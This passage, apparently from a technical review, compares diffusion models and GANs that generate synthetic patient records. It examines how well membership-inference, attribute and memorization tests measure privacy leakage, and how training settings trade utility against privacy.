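That result is surprisingly strong, because one person among tens of thousands hardly changes how often a value appears in a column. If 10% of 70,000 synthetic people are smokers, random sampling alone makes the number of smokers vary by about 80 between tables, while adding one smoker to the training data should raise the expected number by about one. The attack may have worked because Zhu and colleagues trained the shadow models on much smaller samples, or because the two groups of tables differed in some other way.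 In the MIDST competition, the best black-box attack on single tables found only 25% of members at a false-positive rate of 10%. This benchmark therefore doesn't give a hospital good reason to expect that an attacker would identify 97% of its patients correctly.

The evidence that TabDDPM retained individual records is stronger for the census data and the Californian housing data than for the one health dataset. On the housing data, one of the close-match attacks scored 89 and the shadow-model attack scored 86, so two very different methods found leakage. The same close-match attack scored 49 on the census data.

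The smaller membership scores mean little. Almost all are multiples of 2.86, as they would be if an attack made about 70 guesses. With so few guesses, an attack that had learned nothing could easily score 20, especially as Zhu and colleagues report the best of five attacks, so three of the generators can't be ranked by their scores of 0, 11 and 23. ADS-GAN's score of 31 may reflect a real leak, even though its designers built it to make re-identification harder.

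If ADS-GAN's score is roughly right, the table also shows an exception to the trade-off. Prediction models trained on ADS-GAN's records did as well as those trained on TabDDPM's, and its measured membership risk was a third of TabDDPM's. A classifier could recognize ADS-GAN's records as synthetic far more easily than TabDDPM's, but that may not matter to a hospital that wants to release data only for building prediction models.

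TabDDPM did not stand out on the other attacks. Zhu and colleagues describe it as vulnerable to attribute inference in one place and resistant in another. Its attribute inference risk was zero on two datasets and lower than that of two GANs on the cardiovascular data. They also call its linkability risk high, but no generator scored above 2.5 out of 100 on that test.

They also built a latent diffusion model and later protected it with differential privacy. The unprotected version scored 97 for membership risk on the cardiovascular data, again because of the shadow-model attack. On the housing data, a close-match attack scored 94. Loss-based attacks have found almost no leakage from TabSyn, which also runs its diffusion in a latent space. The housing result is a reason to doubt that latent diffusion alone protects people, although the two models differ in other ways.

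### Close matches in lists of diagnosis codes

Other papers report that a diffusion model can produce faithful patient records and still protect privacy. Several rely on the close-match membership test and the nearest-neighbour attribute test from the 2022 benchmark of GANs by Yan, Yan and colleagues.

Yuan and colleagues used both tests on EHRDiff, which they trained on MIMIC-III with 1,782 diagnosis and procedure codes. EHRDiff's records were clearly better than those of five GANs. They included 1,770 of the codes, while the best GAN produced 1,060 and medGAN only 643. On a separate set of intensive-care records, a model trained on EHRDiff's output predicted death with an AUROC of 0.841, compared with 0.848 for a model trained on real records. They did not report privacy tests on that second dataset, so their evidence for privacy and for near-real predictions comes from different patients.

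On MIMIC-III, the membership F1 was 0.296 for EHRDiff and 0.294 for medGAN. Yuan and colleagues concluded that EHRDiff protects patients well. But the two scores are almost the same even though EHRDiff had 1,770 codes and medGAN had 643, so the test may not be measuring anything that depends on what the generator learned.

When Yuan and colleagues removed a step that scales the network's inputs and outputs, the model produced only 432 codes, yet its membership score rose from 0.295 to 0.318. A broken generator might score higher because it makes many nearly empty records, which are close to every patient who has only a few codes. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that their results revealed possible drawbacks in the privacy measures.

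Han and colleagues tested EHR-D3PM on MIMIC-III and on two private datasets with 1.67 million and 1.86 million patients. On the larger private dataset, they trained models to predict six diseases. For five of them, models trained on EHR-D3PM's records came within 0.005 of the AUROC of models trained on real data. The sixth was hypertensive heart disease, which only 0.6% of patients had. For that disease, the AUROC was 0.911 with EHR-D3PM's records, 0.926 with real data, 0.837 with TabDDPM's and 0.822 with EHRDiff's. Few other comparisons on patient data report how well a generator works for a rare disease.

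TabSyn worked well on the first 100 diagnosis codes but much worse when trained on 200 or more. The researchers suggest that its autoencoder struggles with long lists of codes that are almost all absent. A good result for TabSyn on an ordinary table of 40 columns may therefore not apply to a hospital's full list of diagnoses.

EHR-D3PM had slightly lower membership and attribute inference scores than TabDDPM and EHRDiff on all three datasets, and it produced more faithful records. On MIMIC-III, its membership F1 was 0.432, compared with 0.462 for TabDDPM and 0.445 for EHRDiff. Taken at face value, these results are evidence against a strict trade-off between privacy and utility. Med-WGAN, a GAN, had lower membership scores than EHR-D3PM on both private datasets (0.339 vs. 0.344 and 0.398 vs. 0.406).

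The threshold for a match was so loose, however, that these membership scores are a poor measure of copying. Han and colleagues flagged a patient if any synthetic row was less than 3 away in Euclidean distance, which allows up to eight codes to differ. Their MIMIC-III records average about ten codes each, so a synthetic row with just two of a patient's ten codes and no others would count as a match. Han and colleagues describe more advanced attacks on diffusion models for patient records as largely unexplored.

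Privacy scores can't be compared between papers. EHRDiff scored 0.296 on MIMIC-III in its developers' test and 0.445 in Han and colleagues' test. TabDDPM scored 0.291 in the study by Ceritli and colleagues and 0.462 in Han and colleagues' test. The papers prepared the data and divided the patients differently, and they may also have used different thresholds. Comparing EHRDiff's 0.296 from one paper with EHR-D3PM's 0.432 from another would suggest that EHRDiff leaks less, but the only direct comparison suggests the opposite.

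The attribute scores have no held-out control, so they mix leakage with correct guesses from general patterns. But they show that diffusion models aren't always the riskiest. EMR-WGAN, a GAN that works directly on the codes, had the highest attribute score on MIMIC-III in both papers and on both private datasets. On the larger private dataset, it scored 0.132, compared with 0.093 for TabDDPM and 0.078 for EHR-D3PM.

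Han and colleagues also used EHR-D3PM for data augmentation. They added synthetic patients to 5,000 real ones and steered the generator towards the disease they wanted to predict, which raised the share of diabetes cases from 7% to 20%. This improved prediction more than adding more real patients did, probably because the real patients included fewer cases. But the generator was trained on a database of 1.86 million patients, so a hospital that had only the 5,000 could not expect the same gain.

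### A better model with lower risk?

Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) present TCDiff, a model that generates numbers, categories and text together, even when some patients have no data of one kind. They tested it on MIMIC-III, on eICU (intensive-care records from more than 200 US hospitals) and on about 60,000 records from a traditional Chinese medicine hospital. With complete MIMIC-III data, TCDiff's R², a measure of how well the synthetic data agree with the real data, was 0.746, compared with 0.648 for TabDDPM. When two thirds of the data were missing, TCDiff's R² was 0.695, compared with 0.351 for TabDDPM.

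One comparison used the same two privacy tests as the 2022 GAN benchmark and found the lowest risks for TCDiff and a general latent diffusion model. The paper attributes the latent model's good privacy to its less faithful records. The results don't fit that explanation, because the latent model had a higher R² than TabDDPM and all three GANs tested, but lower privacy risks.

Comparing the full TCDiff with a version that lacks its two main design features is more informative. The full model was more faithful on all three datasets and had lower attribute risk, but its membership risk was slightly higher on each.

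| Data | R², basic and full model | Attribute risk, basic and full | Membership risk, basic and full |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III | 0.608 → 0.723 | 0.315 → 0.200 | 0.358 → 0.374 |
| eICU | 0.617 → 0.717 | 0.309 → 0.265 | 0.357 → 0.368 |
| Chinese medicine | 0.647 → 0.728 | 0.311 → 0.242 | 0.357 → 0.362 |

The rise in membership risk is small and reported without a margin of error, so it is only weak evidence of a trade-off. The fall in attribute risk is larger but hard to explain. A more faithful synthetic table should make it easier to guess a patient's unknown values from general patterns, so a test without a held-out control would normally show a higher risk. The full model may leak less, or the attack may just happen to work less well on it.

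These figures are all averages over versions of the data with 0% to 67% missing. A generator trained with most of the data missing can reveal less about each patient, so the averages may understate the privacy risk for a hospital with nearly complete records. Yan, Xu and colleagues write that the model offers comprehensive privacy guarantees, but they provide no mathematical guarantee. They also call the balance between utility and privacy unresolved when discussing limitations.

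### Attacks that do no better than guessing

In *Computationally efficient and stable real-world synthetic emergency room electronic health record data*, Aguirre, Yu and colleagues (2024) compared TabDDPM with CTGAN and with CTABGAN+, a more recent GAN for mixed-type tables. They used records of 111,228 patients from an emergency department in South Korea, and the task was to predict death in hospital.

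| Training records | Logistic regression | Random forest | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.790 | 0.801 | 0.814 |
| TabDDPM | 0.748 | 0.788 | 0.800 |
| CTABGAN+ | 0.786 | 0.778 | 0.790 |
| CTGAN | 0.634 | 0.650 | 0.532 |

TabDDPM gave the best synthetic records for the two methods based on decision trees, but CTABGAN+ was better for logistic regression, which medical researchers often use. TabDDPM produced too few patients with each of the 16 diagnoses in the data, and the shortfall tended to be larger for rarer diagnoses. The synthetic data had 580 patients with severe liver disease, 27% fewer than the 792 in the real data. The shortfall was only 1% for tumours, leukaemia and lymphoma, which more than a third of patients had.

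The membership attack scored 0.467 for TabDDPM, 0.483 for CTABGAN+ and 0.479 for CTGAN, where random guessing would score 0.5. Aguirre and colleagues conclude that all three are secure against this attack. With more than 100,000 patients and mostly common diagnoses, leakage may well have been low on average. But the attack gave about the same result for CTGAN, whose records were much less useful, and nothing in the study shows that it would have detected a leak. The researchers also trained TabDDPM for 75,000 steps instead of 50,000 to see how it behaved when overfitted. Running the attack on that version could have helped show whether it worked.

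TabDDPM's synthetic rows also passed the distance checks. The 5th percentile of their distances to real records was 0.300, compared with 0.220 for distances among the real records. CTGAN scored 0.967 and looked safest, as expected given its unrealistic records. TabDDPM's result suggests that it did not copy patients on a large scale, but the closest 5% of rows in a table this size is more than 5,000 rows, which could include many copies.

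A stronger privacy test using shadow models would have been practical for TabDDPM, which took less than five minutes to train. At that speed, a hospital could train 1,200 shadow models on a single graphics card in about four days. CTABGAN+ took two hours and 41 minutes to train, so the same test would take more than four months.

Membership attacks also did little better than chance in the newer comparison by Shu and colleagues, which raises a similar doubt. Neither study used an attack based on the diffusion loss, the kind that succeeded against two diffusion models on the public diabetes dataset. The weaker attacks they used could therefore have missed a leak that a stronger one would find.

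### The pattern across many datasets

In the widest of these comparisons, published in July 2026, Nanevski and colleagues tested 11 generators on nine datasets with 33 measures. No generator was best on all of them. The researchers used principal component analysis, which finds the combination of measures that varies most across all the results. The main pattern was that tables that scored well on fidelity and utility tended to score badly on privacy. This pattern was similar across several of the datasets.

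This is better evidence for a general trade-off than the single comparison by Ceritli and colleagues, because it doesn't depend on one privacy measure or a few small tables. It is less informative about diffusion models because TabDiff was the only one in the study. Three of the other generators had differential privacy, which gives up some accuracy to protect privacy. The pattern could come from a contrast between good generators and poor or heavily protected ones, even if the best few differed in privacy for other reasons. A hospital choosing between TabDiff and another diffusion model can't use the study to predict which will leak more.

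The datasets also included census records and answers to a personality test. The heart-failure dataset was itself synthetic, so tests on it could not directly measure leakage about real patients. Nanevski and colleagues used the recommended settings for most generators, and those settings may not have suited every dataset equally well.

Comparisons on nine datasets found no way to predict the best generator from a dataset's features, such as its size or column types. With so few datasets, they could easily have missed a relationship. For now, though, a hospital has to try several generators on its own records.

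### The comparisons side by side

| Study | Data | Generators | Utility finding | Privacy test | Privacy finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yan, Yan and colleagues | Two US medical centres | Five GANs, one crude generator | Best generator depends on the use | Close matches, attribute guesses, re-identification | Risks called low, but the F1 scores lack a suitable baseline |
| Ceritli and colleagues | MIMIC-III and three small health datasets | TabDDPM, VAE, two GANs | TabDDPM equals or nearly equals real data | Median distance, close matches | TabDDPM usually looks worst, but not on MIMIC-III |
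| Yuan and colleagues | MIMIC-III; utility also on two other datasets | EHRDiff, five GANs | EHRDiff covers nearly all codes | Close matches, attribute guesses | Middling scores; membership test barely separates most generators |
| Han and colleagues | MIMIC-III, two large private datasets | EHR-D3PM, three other diffusion models, two GANs | EHR-D3PM close to real data, even for a rare disease | Close matches with a loose threshold, attribute guesses | EHR-D3PM slightly lower than TabDDPM and EHRDiff |
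| Zhu and colleagues | One health dataset, three others | TabDDPM, three GANs, Gaussian copula | TabDDPM first or joint first | Anonymeter, five membership attacks | TabDDPM has by far the highest membership risk; its size is uncertain |
| Aguirre and colleagues | 111,228 emergency patients | TabDDPM, two GANs | TabDDPM best for two of three prediction methods | Distances, one membership attack | All at chance; no sign that the attack could detect a leak |
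| Yan, Xu and colleagues | MIMIC-III, eICU, Chinese medicine | TCDiff, three other diffusion models, three GANs | TCDiff most faithful, especially with missing data | Close matches, attribute guesses | Low risks reported; membership risk slightly above the basic version |
| Nanevski and colleagues | Nine mostly medical datasets | TabDiff and ten others | No generator best on everything | Several measures, including Anonymeter | Better fidelity and utility tend to go with worse privacy |
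| Shu and colleagues | Hospital visits in Boston and North Carolina | EHRDiB, ScoEHR, TabSyn, TabDiff and others | ScoEHR almost equals real data on grouped measurements | Membership attack without the diffusion loss | At or near chance for ScoEHR, TabSyn and TabDiff |

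## Why high utility and high leakage tend to occur together

In several of these comparisons, the generators that produced the most useful records also had the worst privacy scores. A poor score can mean that synthetic records lie close to real ones, which is leakage if the generator has memorized particular patients' records but not if it has only learned what diabetes patients are generally like.

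A comparison with held-out patients can distinguish the two causes, but many published distance scores don't include one, so either cause makes privacy look poor.

Part of the apparent trade-off therefore comes from measures that penalize realism. The explanation for the rest starts with what a diffusion model's training loss rewards.

### What a perfectly trained model would generate

Take a training set of three patients with one column, HbA1c, on the bell-curve scale. Their values are $x_1=-1$, $x_2=0$ and, for Ines, $x_3=1.5$. At step $t$ the network receives a noisy value $x$ and has to guess the noise in it. If $x$ came from patient $i$, the noise was

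$$\epsilon_i=\frac{x-\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_i}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}.$$

Small amounts of noise are more common than large ones, so patient $i$ produces this noisy value with a frequency proportional to $p_i=e^{-\epsilon_i^2/2}$. The network can give only one guess $g$ for each noisy value, and its average squared error there is proportional to $\sum_i p_i(\epsilon_i-g)^2$. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best guess, a weighted average of the three possible noises. Converted into a guess at the clean value, it is

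$$\hat x_0=\sum_{i=1}^{3} w_i x_i,\qquad w_i=\frac{p_i}{p_1+p_2+p_3}.$$

This is the ideal denoiser, and no network can have a lower training loss. The table shows its weights and its estimate for a noisy value of 0.8.

| Noise | Weight of patient at −1 | Weight of patient at 0 | Weight of Ines (1.5) | Guess at clean value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy ($\bar\alpha_t=0.01$) | 30% | 33% | 37% | 0.25 |
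| Moderate ($\bar\alpha_t=0.81$) | 0.1% | 29% | 71% | 1.06 |
| Light ($\bar\alpha_t=0.99$) | 0% | 0.03% | 99.97% | 1.50 |

The guess is close to an average of all three patients when the noise is heavy, but it is Ines's own value when the noise is light, even though 0.8 is only just past the halfway point between her value and the other patient's value of 0. If the noisy value were 0.7, the guess with light noise would be almost exactly 0.

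Generation ends with the lightly noised steps. As the noise approaches zero, the nearest patient's weight approaches 1, so the last steps move every value to −1, 0 or 1.5. A model that minimized its loss perfectly would only copy the three patients it trained on, and would never generate a patient with an HbA1c of 0.7.

The result is the same with 8,000 patients and many columns, except that the sum has 8,000 terms. *Understanding and Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models for Tabular Data* (Fang, Jiang et al., 2025) adapts a proof from image generation to show that a perfect version of TabSyn's diffusion model would reproduce the encoded training records exactly, although the decoder might still change some values. *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* (Bonnaire, Urfin et al., 2025) mentions an exception for training sets that grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. No hospital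 is likely to have that many patients, since even 40 yes-or-no columns allow about a trillion different rows.

### Why real models stop short

Real diffusion models generate new records, so they must not be reaching this minimum. One reason is limited capacity. The ideal denoiser for light noise is a jagged function. In the example, its estimate jumps from 0 to 1.5 as the noisy value goes from 0.7 to 0.8. A network of a given size can represent only a limited number of jumps, so above a certain number of training records it can learn only a smooth approximation, however long it trains.

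Below that number, the outcome depends on when training stops. Neural networks tend to learn smooth functions before jagged ones. Early in training, the guess would rise gradually between 0 and 1.5, and the model could generate values in between. With much more training, the jumps would appear and the model would no longer generate those values.

Bonnaire and colleagues measured this with small greyscale photographs of faces. They trained networks on between 128 and 32,768 images and counted an output as a copy if it was less than a third as far from its nearest training image as from the second-nearest. In a network with 4 million parameters, they found two separate timescales:

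- The images became good after about 100,000 training steps, regardless of the number of training images.
- Copies began to appear after about 300 steps per training image, which is 300,000 steps for 1,000 images and 2.4 million for 8,000.

The model made good images and no detectable copies between these two points in training. More data lengthens this window. By the same arithmetic, a model trained on fewer than about 330 images would start copying before its images were good. Larger networks reached both points sooner.

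When Bonnaire and colleagues used every training image in every step, the time before copying began still grew in proportion to the number of images. So the delay with larger training sets is not caused by the network processing each image less often.

They also compared the loss on training images with the loss on new ones. The two were almost identical at first, but later the training loss kept falling while the loss on new images rose. This gap opened some time before copies appeared, and loss-based membership attacks use the same gap. A diffusion model can therefore leak membership even when none of its output looks copied. This may be why the 20 synthetic bank tables that Yao and colleagues attacked had all passed the distance test.

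The step counts apply to one kind of network and one set of face images, so a hospital can't use them to decide when to stop training. The researchers also derived the general pattern mathematically for a simplified model, but separate evidence is needed to tell whether it holds for mixed-type tables.

### Do 20% to 80% of synthetic rows copy a patient?

Fang and colleagues applied the same one-third rule to tables. They measured the distance between a synthetic row $x$ and a training record $x'$ with $M$ columns as

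$$d(x,x')=\frac{1}{M}\left(\mathrm{norm}\sqrt{\sum_{\text{numerical}}(x_i-x'_i)^2}+\sum_{\text{categorical}}\mathbf{1}[x_j\neq x'_j]\right),$$

where "norm" rescales the numerical part to between 0 and 1. The memorization ratio is the share of synthetic rows that meet the rule. The table shows it for two diffusion models and for CTGAN, a GAN. The last column comes from a separate test on TabSyn, with equal numbers of training and held-out records, where 50% is the expected result without copying.

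| Data | Numerical / categorical columns | TabDDPM | TabSyn | CTGAN | TabSyn rows closer to a training than a held-out record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit-card defaults | 14 / 11 | 19% | 20% | 13% | 51% |
| Heart disease | 5 / 7 | 25% | 25% | – | 50% |
| Census incomes | 6 / 9 | 31% | 29% | 22% | 50% |
| Online shoppers | 10 / 8 | 31% | 28% | 20% | 53% |
| Telescope signals | 10 / 1 | 78% | 80% | 74% | 50% |
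| Diseased trees | 5 / 1 | 98% | 98% | – | 52% |

Fang and colleagues conclude that memorization is widespread in tabular diffusion models, but the high ratios are inconsistent with the last column. If 80% of the telescope rows were near-copies of training records, those rows and about half of the others would be closer to a training record, for a total of around 90%. The actual share was 50%, even though the model in that test was trained on only half of the data, which should have made copying more likely.

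New real records can also meet the one-third rule by chance. Suppose the training records are spread evenly around a new record, in $m$ effective dimensions (the number of directions in which the data really vary). The number of training records within a distance $r$ is then proportional to $r^m$. If the second-nearest record is at distance $r$, the nearest is equally likely to be anywhere inside that radius. The chance that it is within a third of the distance is

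$$\Pr\left(d_1<\tfrac{1}{3}d_2\right)=\left(\tfrac{1}{3}\right)^m.$$

This is 33% in one dimension, 11% in two and 0.4% in five. It is almost zero for face images, which have many effective dimensions, and Bonnaire and colleagues found no copies early in training. It could be substantial for a table with strongly related columns. In the five-row toy table of ages and sarcoidosis, one of the five synthetic rows meets the rule, and so does one of the five held-out patients.

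The distance formula can probably explain a ratio of 80%. Chance matches of this kind can't, because they would require a fifth of a dimension. To rescale the numerical part, the formula subtracts the smallest distance, but the published definition isn't entirely clear about whether this is the smallest overall or for each synthetic row. If it is for each row, the numerically nearest record always gets a numerical distance of zero, and the rule is met whenever that record also has the same categories. In the telescope and tree data, the only categorical column is the class to predict, and neighbouring records usually share it. This would also explain why CTGAN scored 74% on the telescope data although its rows covered the real data poorly.

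Even without this problem, the formula defines copying loosely. All the numerical columns together count for no more than one mismatched category. In one pair classed as memorized, the real person was a 67-year-old self-employed salesman with a doctorate who worked 40 hours a week. The synthetic person was 50 and worked 60 hours, but all the categories matched. This may still be leakage if no one else in the population has that combination of categories, but the two records are not nearly identical.

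A held-out baseline would help with all of these problems. The hospital could compute the ratio for its 8,000 held-out patients as if they were synthetic. If 24% of them and 25% of synthetic rows met the rule, there would be little sign of copying. Fang and colleagues give no such baseline for the ratio, and they regard this as an advantage because a result that depends on held-out records changes with the choice of those records. With thousands of held-out patients, however, that variation is small, and the hospital can measure it by repeating the split.

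### More training and fewer records

Changes in the ratio are more informative than its level, but the ratio can rise either because the model memorises records or because it learns to make realistic rows. The ratio rose during training and then levelled off, after about 500 passes through the data for TabSyn on two of the datasets. TabDDPM's ratio was still fluctuating after several thousand passes. The second cause may explain part of this rise. An unrealistic row is far from every record, so its nearest and second-nearest records are about equally distant and it fails the one-third rule. As the rows become more realistic, the ratio should rise towards the level for held-out records even if the model memorises none.

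The effect of training-set size is better evidence of retention. Fang and colleagues trained TabSyn on random samples containing 0.1%, 1%, 10%, 50% and 100% of the training records. The smallest samples gave the highest ratios on all four datasets tested. For the shoppers data, the ratio was noticeably higher even with 10% of the records, while for the telescope data the increase was clear only at 0.1%. The chance formula doesn't depend on the number of records, so it doesn't predict this increase. But 0.1% is only 10 to 29 records, too few for the assumption of evenly spread neighbours to hold.

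This fits the face experiments and Cheng and Bahmani's finding that a membership attack on TabDDPM worked far better with a smaller training set. Small training sets therefore probably lead diffusion models to retain more about individuals, though the published memorization ratios don't show how much.

### Some records attract many matches

An average ratio also doesn't show whose records the model retains. In *A Closer Look on Memorization in Tabular Diffusion Model*, Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) counted how many synthetic rows met the one-third rule for each training record. Most records had few matches, and a small group had many. They then removed the most-matched records from the census data, retrained TabDDPM and compared the results with those from removing records at random.

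| Share of records removed | Ratio after random removal | Ratio after removing the most-matched |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.3% | 31.3% |
| 5% | 31.8% | 26.1% |
| 10% | 26.4% | 19.4% |
| 20% | 27.6% | 19.9% |

Removing the top 10% cut the ratio by 38%, compared with 16% for random removal. The difference is fairly large, but the results are noisy. Randomly removing 5% of the records left the ratio almost unchanged, while removing 10% lowered it by five percentage points, for no obvious reason.

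The most-matched records tended to meet the rule slightly earlier in training than the others, and they switched between meeting it and failing it more often. In the face experiments, by contrast, copying began late and then increased. Chance matches could also come and go in this way, because small changes to the model move synthetic rows across the threshold. Some records may also match often because of where they lie in the data. If only one record has a combination of categories that looks fairly common, it will be the closest match for every synthetic row with that combination. Counting matches with held-out patients would show how much of the concentration of matches in certain records comes from their position in the data.

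The researchers also used records' behaviour early in training, instead of the final counts, to choose which ones to remove. Removing 10% of the records this way lowered TabDDPM's ratio by 14% on the census data, 7% on the shoppers data and 3% on the credit-card data, averaged over five runs. Memorization may therefore be less concentrated in other datasets than the census result suggests, or harder to predict early.

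### Why rare patients are the most exposed

Fang and colleagues selected these records by their number of matches, not by how unusual the people were. The ideal denoiser's behaviour is a more direct reason to expect rare patients to be exposed. A record gets about 99% of the weight at its own position once the standard deviation of the noise falls below roughly a third of the distance to its closest neighbour. A patient whose closest neighbour is 0.03 away reaches this weight only when the noise falls to 0.01, whereas Ines, whose closest neighbour in the three-patient example is 1.5 away, reaches it at 0.5.

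A specific guess for Ines therefore lowers the loss over a much wider range of noise levels. The feature the network must learn for her is also broader and smoother, and networks usually learn such features sooner. This suggests that a diffusion model could retain isolated patients well before it starts to copy common ones. This is an inference from the formula, and the face experiments did not test it.

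Accurate statistics about small groups can also reveal individual patients. Suppose 80 of the 8,000 training patients have sarcoidosis. Each contributes one eightieth of the group's average HbA1c, so replacing one patient would barely change the average the generator learns. But if Ines is the only patient from the small rural hospital with both type 1 diabetes and sarcoidosis, the average for that group is her own value, and a generator that reproduces it accurately discloses her HbA1c.

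Attacks on other generators support this. Scassola and colleagues ran the same shadow-model attack on the most unusual record and on a typical one in census data. The unusual record had the higher average score for all seven generators they attacked this way, none of which was a diffusion model. For Synthpop, the AUROC was 0.79 for the unusual record and 0.67 for the typical one, and for a generator based on random forests, 0.63 and 0.51. For Baynet, the scores were nearly equal, at 0.83 and 0.82.

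The rare patients most at risk are also the ones some researchers most need. If the hospital removes them from the training data, or uses a generator that smooths out their records, it protects them but makes the synthetic table much less useful for studying their diseases. Removing them can also expose other patients, since someone who had one similar patient in the data may now have none.

### Is the trade-off unavoidable?

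According to Scassola and colleagues, *Synthetic Data – Anonymisation Groundhog Day* (Stadler, Oprisanu and Troncoso, 2022) found that membership attacks worked better on higher-quality synthetic data. The study also concluded that synthetic data offer no better balance between privacy and quality than traditional anonymization.

In experiments by Scassola and colleagues, every generator without a significant privacy risk produced poor data. On the census data, for example, attacks on TabDDPM did no better than guessing, but its synthetic records were much farther from the training records than held-out records were. When trained on 1,000 records, TabDDPM probably leaked little because it had learned little about the data. Such failures make utility and leakage correlate across generators, but they don't prove that a good generator must leak.

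They disagree with the conclusion about traditional methods because some of their generators gave more realistic data than noise-based anonymization at the same measured level of risk. However, the anonymization method they used for comparison adds noise to each column independently, which damages the relationships between columns. A better method might have done as well as the generators.

The face experiments provide the strongest evidence that the trade-off is avoidable. Image quality peaked long before copying began, so the extra training increased leakage without improving the images. Once the model began to overfit, it also became worse at removing noise from new images. In this situation, a model that generalizes better is both more useful and more private, and stopping earlier or adding more training records could improve both utility and privacy. Methods that mix values from different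 patients during training, such as TabCutMix, are intended to have the same effect.

Better generalization can't remove the conflict between utility and privacy when a fact depends on one patient's record. A researcher can learn that fact from the synthetic table only if including the record changes the table, and a noticeable change may let an attacker tell that the patient was in the training data. The conflict comes from what the researcher wants to know, so it arises with every kind of generator.

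The conflict between utility and privacy is much weaker for most medical questions, because the answers depend on many patients. A table can show how HbA1c changes with age, or how often people with sarcoidosis are readmitted, without depending much on any one person. The difficult cases are groups of perhaps two to twenty patients, where a real medical pattern may exist but each person still has a large influence on it. If the hospital could add similar patients from other hospitals, Ines might be one of fifty instead of the only one. Researchers would then have better evidence about her condition, and the generator would be less likely to retain her record.

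## Reducing leakage and what it costs in utility

A hospital can often make its generator leak less patient information by changing settings it has to choose anyway, such as how long to train and how many synthetic rows to release. It can also mix patients' values in the training records or leave some patients out. Unlike these methods, differential privacy guarantees each patient some protection, but it usually reduces accuracy more.

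### Settings the hospital already has to choose

Shafieinejad, Emerson and colleagues (2026), in *On Privacy Leakage in Tabular Diffusion Models*, changed these settings one at a time and attacked the resulting generators. The revised version of their study, by Zamanlooy and colleagues, added TabDiff to the original experiments on ClavaDDPM. Each model was trained on a single table of either 20,000 Czech bank transactions or 10,000 hospital stays from the public diabetes dataset. The main attack was the loss-based one that won the MIDST competition, measured by the share of members it found at a false-positive rate of 10%. The table's last column is about DCR, here the share of synthetic rows closer to a training record than to a held-out one.

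| Change | Effect on leakage | Effect on data quality | Did DCR register it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| More training steps | Rises almost steadily | Improves, then levels off | Yes, on the bank data |
| More training records | Falls markedly | Improves on the diabetes data, mixed on the bank data | Yes, on the bank data |
| Larger network | Rises | Improves on the diabetes data, little change on the bank data | No, on the bank data |
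| Larger batches | Rises for ClavaDDPM, mostly falls for TabDiff | Little consistent change | Only partly |
| More diffusion steps | Rises, then levels off | Little change beyond about 50 | No |
| More synthetic rows | Rises, especially with few training records | Improves slightly | No |

Training for too long is the easiest mistake to avoid. The next table shows the quality of ClavaDDPM's synthetic diabetes records. The column error is the average gap between the real and synthetic distributions of a numerical column. The correlation error combines the differences between real and synthetic correlations over all pairs of numerical columns. Beta-recall measures how well the synthetic rows cover the variety of the real ones.

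| Training steps | Column error | Correlation error | Beta-recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.193 | 2.11 | 0.32 |
| 25,000 | 0.021 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| 50,000 | 0.020 | 0.34 | 0.53 |
| 200,000 | 0.033 | 0.14 | 0.66 |
| 500,000 | 0.032 | 0.12 | 0.67 |

The last 300,000 steps improved the synthetic records almost not at all, while leakage generally kept rising with more training. It is harder to choose between stopping at 50,000 steps and stopping at 200,000. The correlation error more than halves between the two, which matters for research. Beta-recall also rises, but Shafieinejad and colleagues compared the synthetic rows with the training records, so a model that had begun to reproduce those records would also score higher. The invented hospital should compare saved versions of its generator with held-out patients and keep the earliest one that is good enough. With TabDiff on the bank data,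 20,000 steps gave records about as good as 100,000.

Adding training records is the one change that clearly reduced leakage and improved utility. When the diabetes training set grew from 1,000 to 20,000 stays, ClavaDDPM leaked less, its beta-recall rose from 0.15 to 0.71 and its correlation error fell from 0.43 to 0.14. The attacker had only three or four shadow models for the two largest sets, instead of the usual seven, but this probably explains little of the drop in leakage, because the attack works almost as well with one. On the bank data, however, increasing the training set from 5,000 to 100,000 transactions improved correlations but reduced beta-recall from 0.61 to 0.34, possibly because the network was the same size and trained for the same number of steps.

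A smaller network leaks less, and how much utility it loses depends on the table. On the bank data, with eight columns, a network with half the width, fewer layers and half the training produced records about as good as the default's. On the diabetes data, with 47 columns, a narrower network had a correlation error of 0.89, compared with 0.33 for the default. Part of that gap is noise. The default's error was about 0.14 in the study's other comparisons, so runs with the same settings can evidently differ a good deal.

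The effect of batch size, the number of records the network processes in each step, is harder to interpret. Shafieinejad and colleagues kept the number of steps fixed, so a model with batches of 8,192 went through the diabetes records 64 times as often as one with batches of 128. ClavaDDPM's extra leakage with large batches may therefore come from extra training. Extra training can't explain why TabDiff mostly leaked less with larger batches, and the researchers have no explanation for the difference between the two models. A hospital has no good reason to pick a batch size for privacy without testing it on its own generator.

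Cutting the number of diffusion steps appears to improve privacy, but some of that gain probably comes from weakening the attack used to measure it. On the diabetes data, ClavaDDPM's records were nearly as good with 50 steps as with the default 2,000, and the loss-based attack did worse. But that attack uses the model's loss at particular noise steps, so it may work less well on a model with few of them. The ensemble attack, the MIDST runner-up that uses only the synthetic rows, showed a much smaller change. Using too few steps can also make the records much less realistic. With five steps, TabDiff's alpha-precision on the diabetes data, a measure of how typical its rows are, fell from 0.94 to 0.24.

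The hospital can also reduce leakage by releasing fewer rows, but this protects patients only if it keeps the generator private. For ClavaDDPM models trained on small samples of the bank data, generating ten times as many rows as there were training records drastically increased leakage. Models with larger training sets were much less affected, though in other runs leakage rose with every increase in the number of rows generated, regardless of training set size. Researchers gain little from the extra rows. When TabDiff's synthetic bank table grew from 20,000 rows to 200,000, its column error fell from 0.009 to 0.006 and its correlation error from 0.059 to 0.052.

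### Attackers with little computing power or poor data

These results assume a well-equipped attacker, but one with fewer resources may do almost as well. When Shafieinejad and colleagues attacked ClavaDDPM using one shadow model, instead of seven for the diabetes data or 20 for the bank data, the white-box attack's success fell by less than three percentage points. A full attack on the diabetes model took about an hour on data-centre graphics cards.

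An attacker's wrong guesses about the generator weakened the attack only when they were large. Attacks did noticeably worse when the shadow models trained for 5,000 steps instead of 200,000, or used ten diffusion steps instead of 2,000. Training the shadow models for too long made little difference. Attacks using shadow models that were too small still worked on the bank data but failed on the diabetes data.

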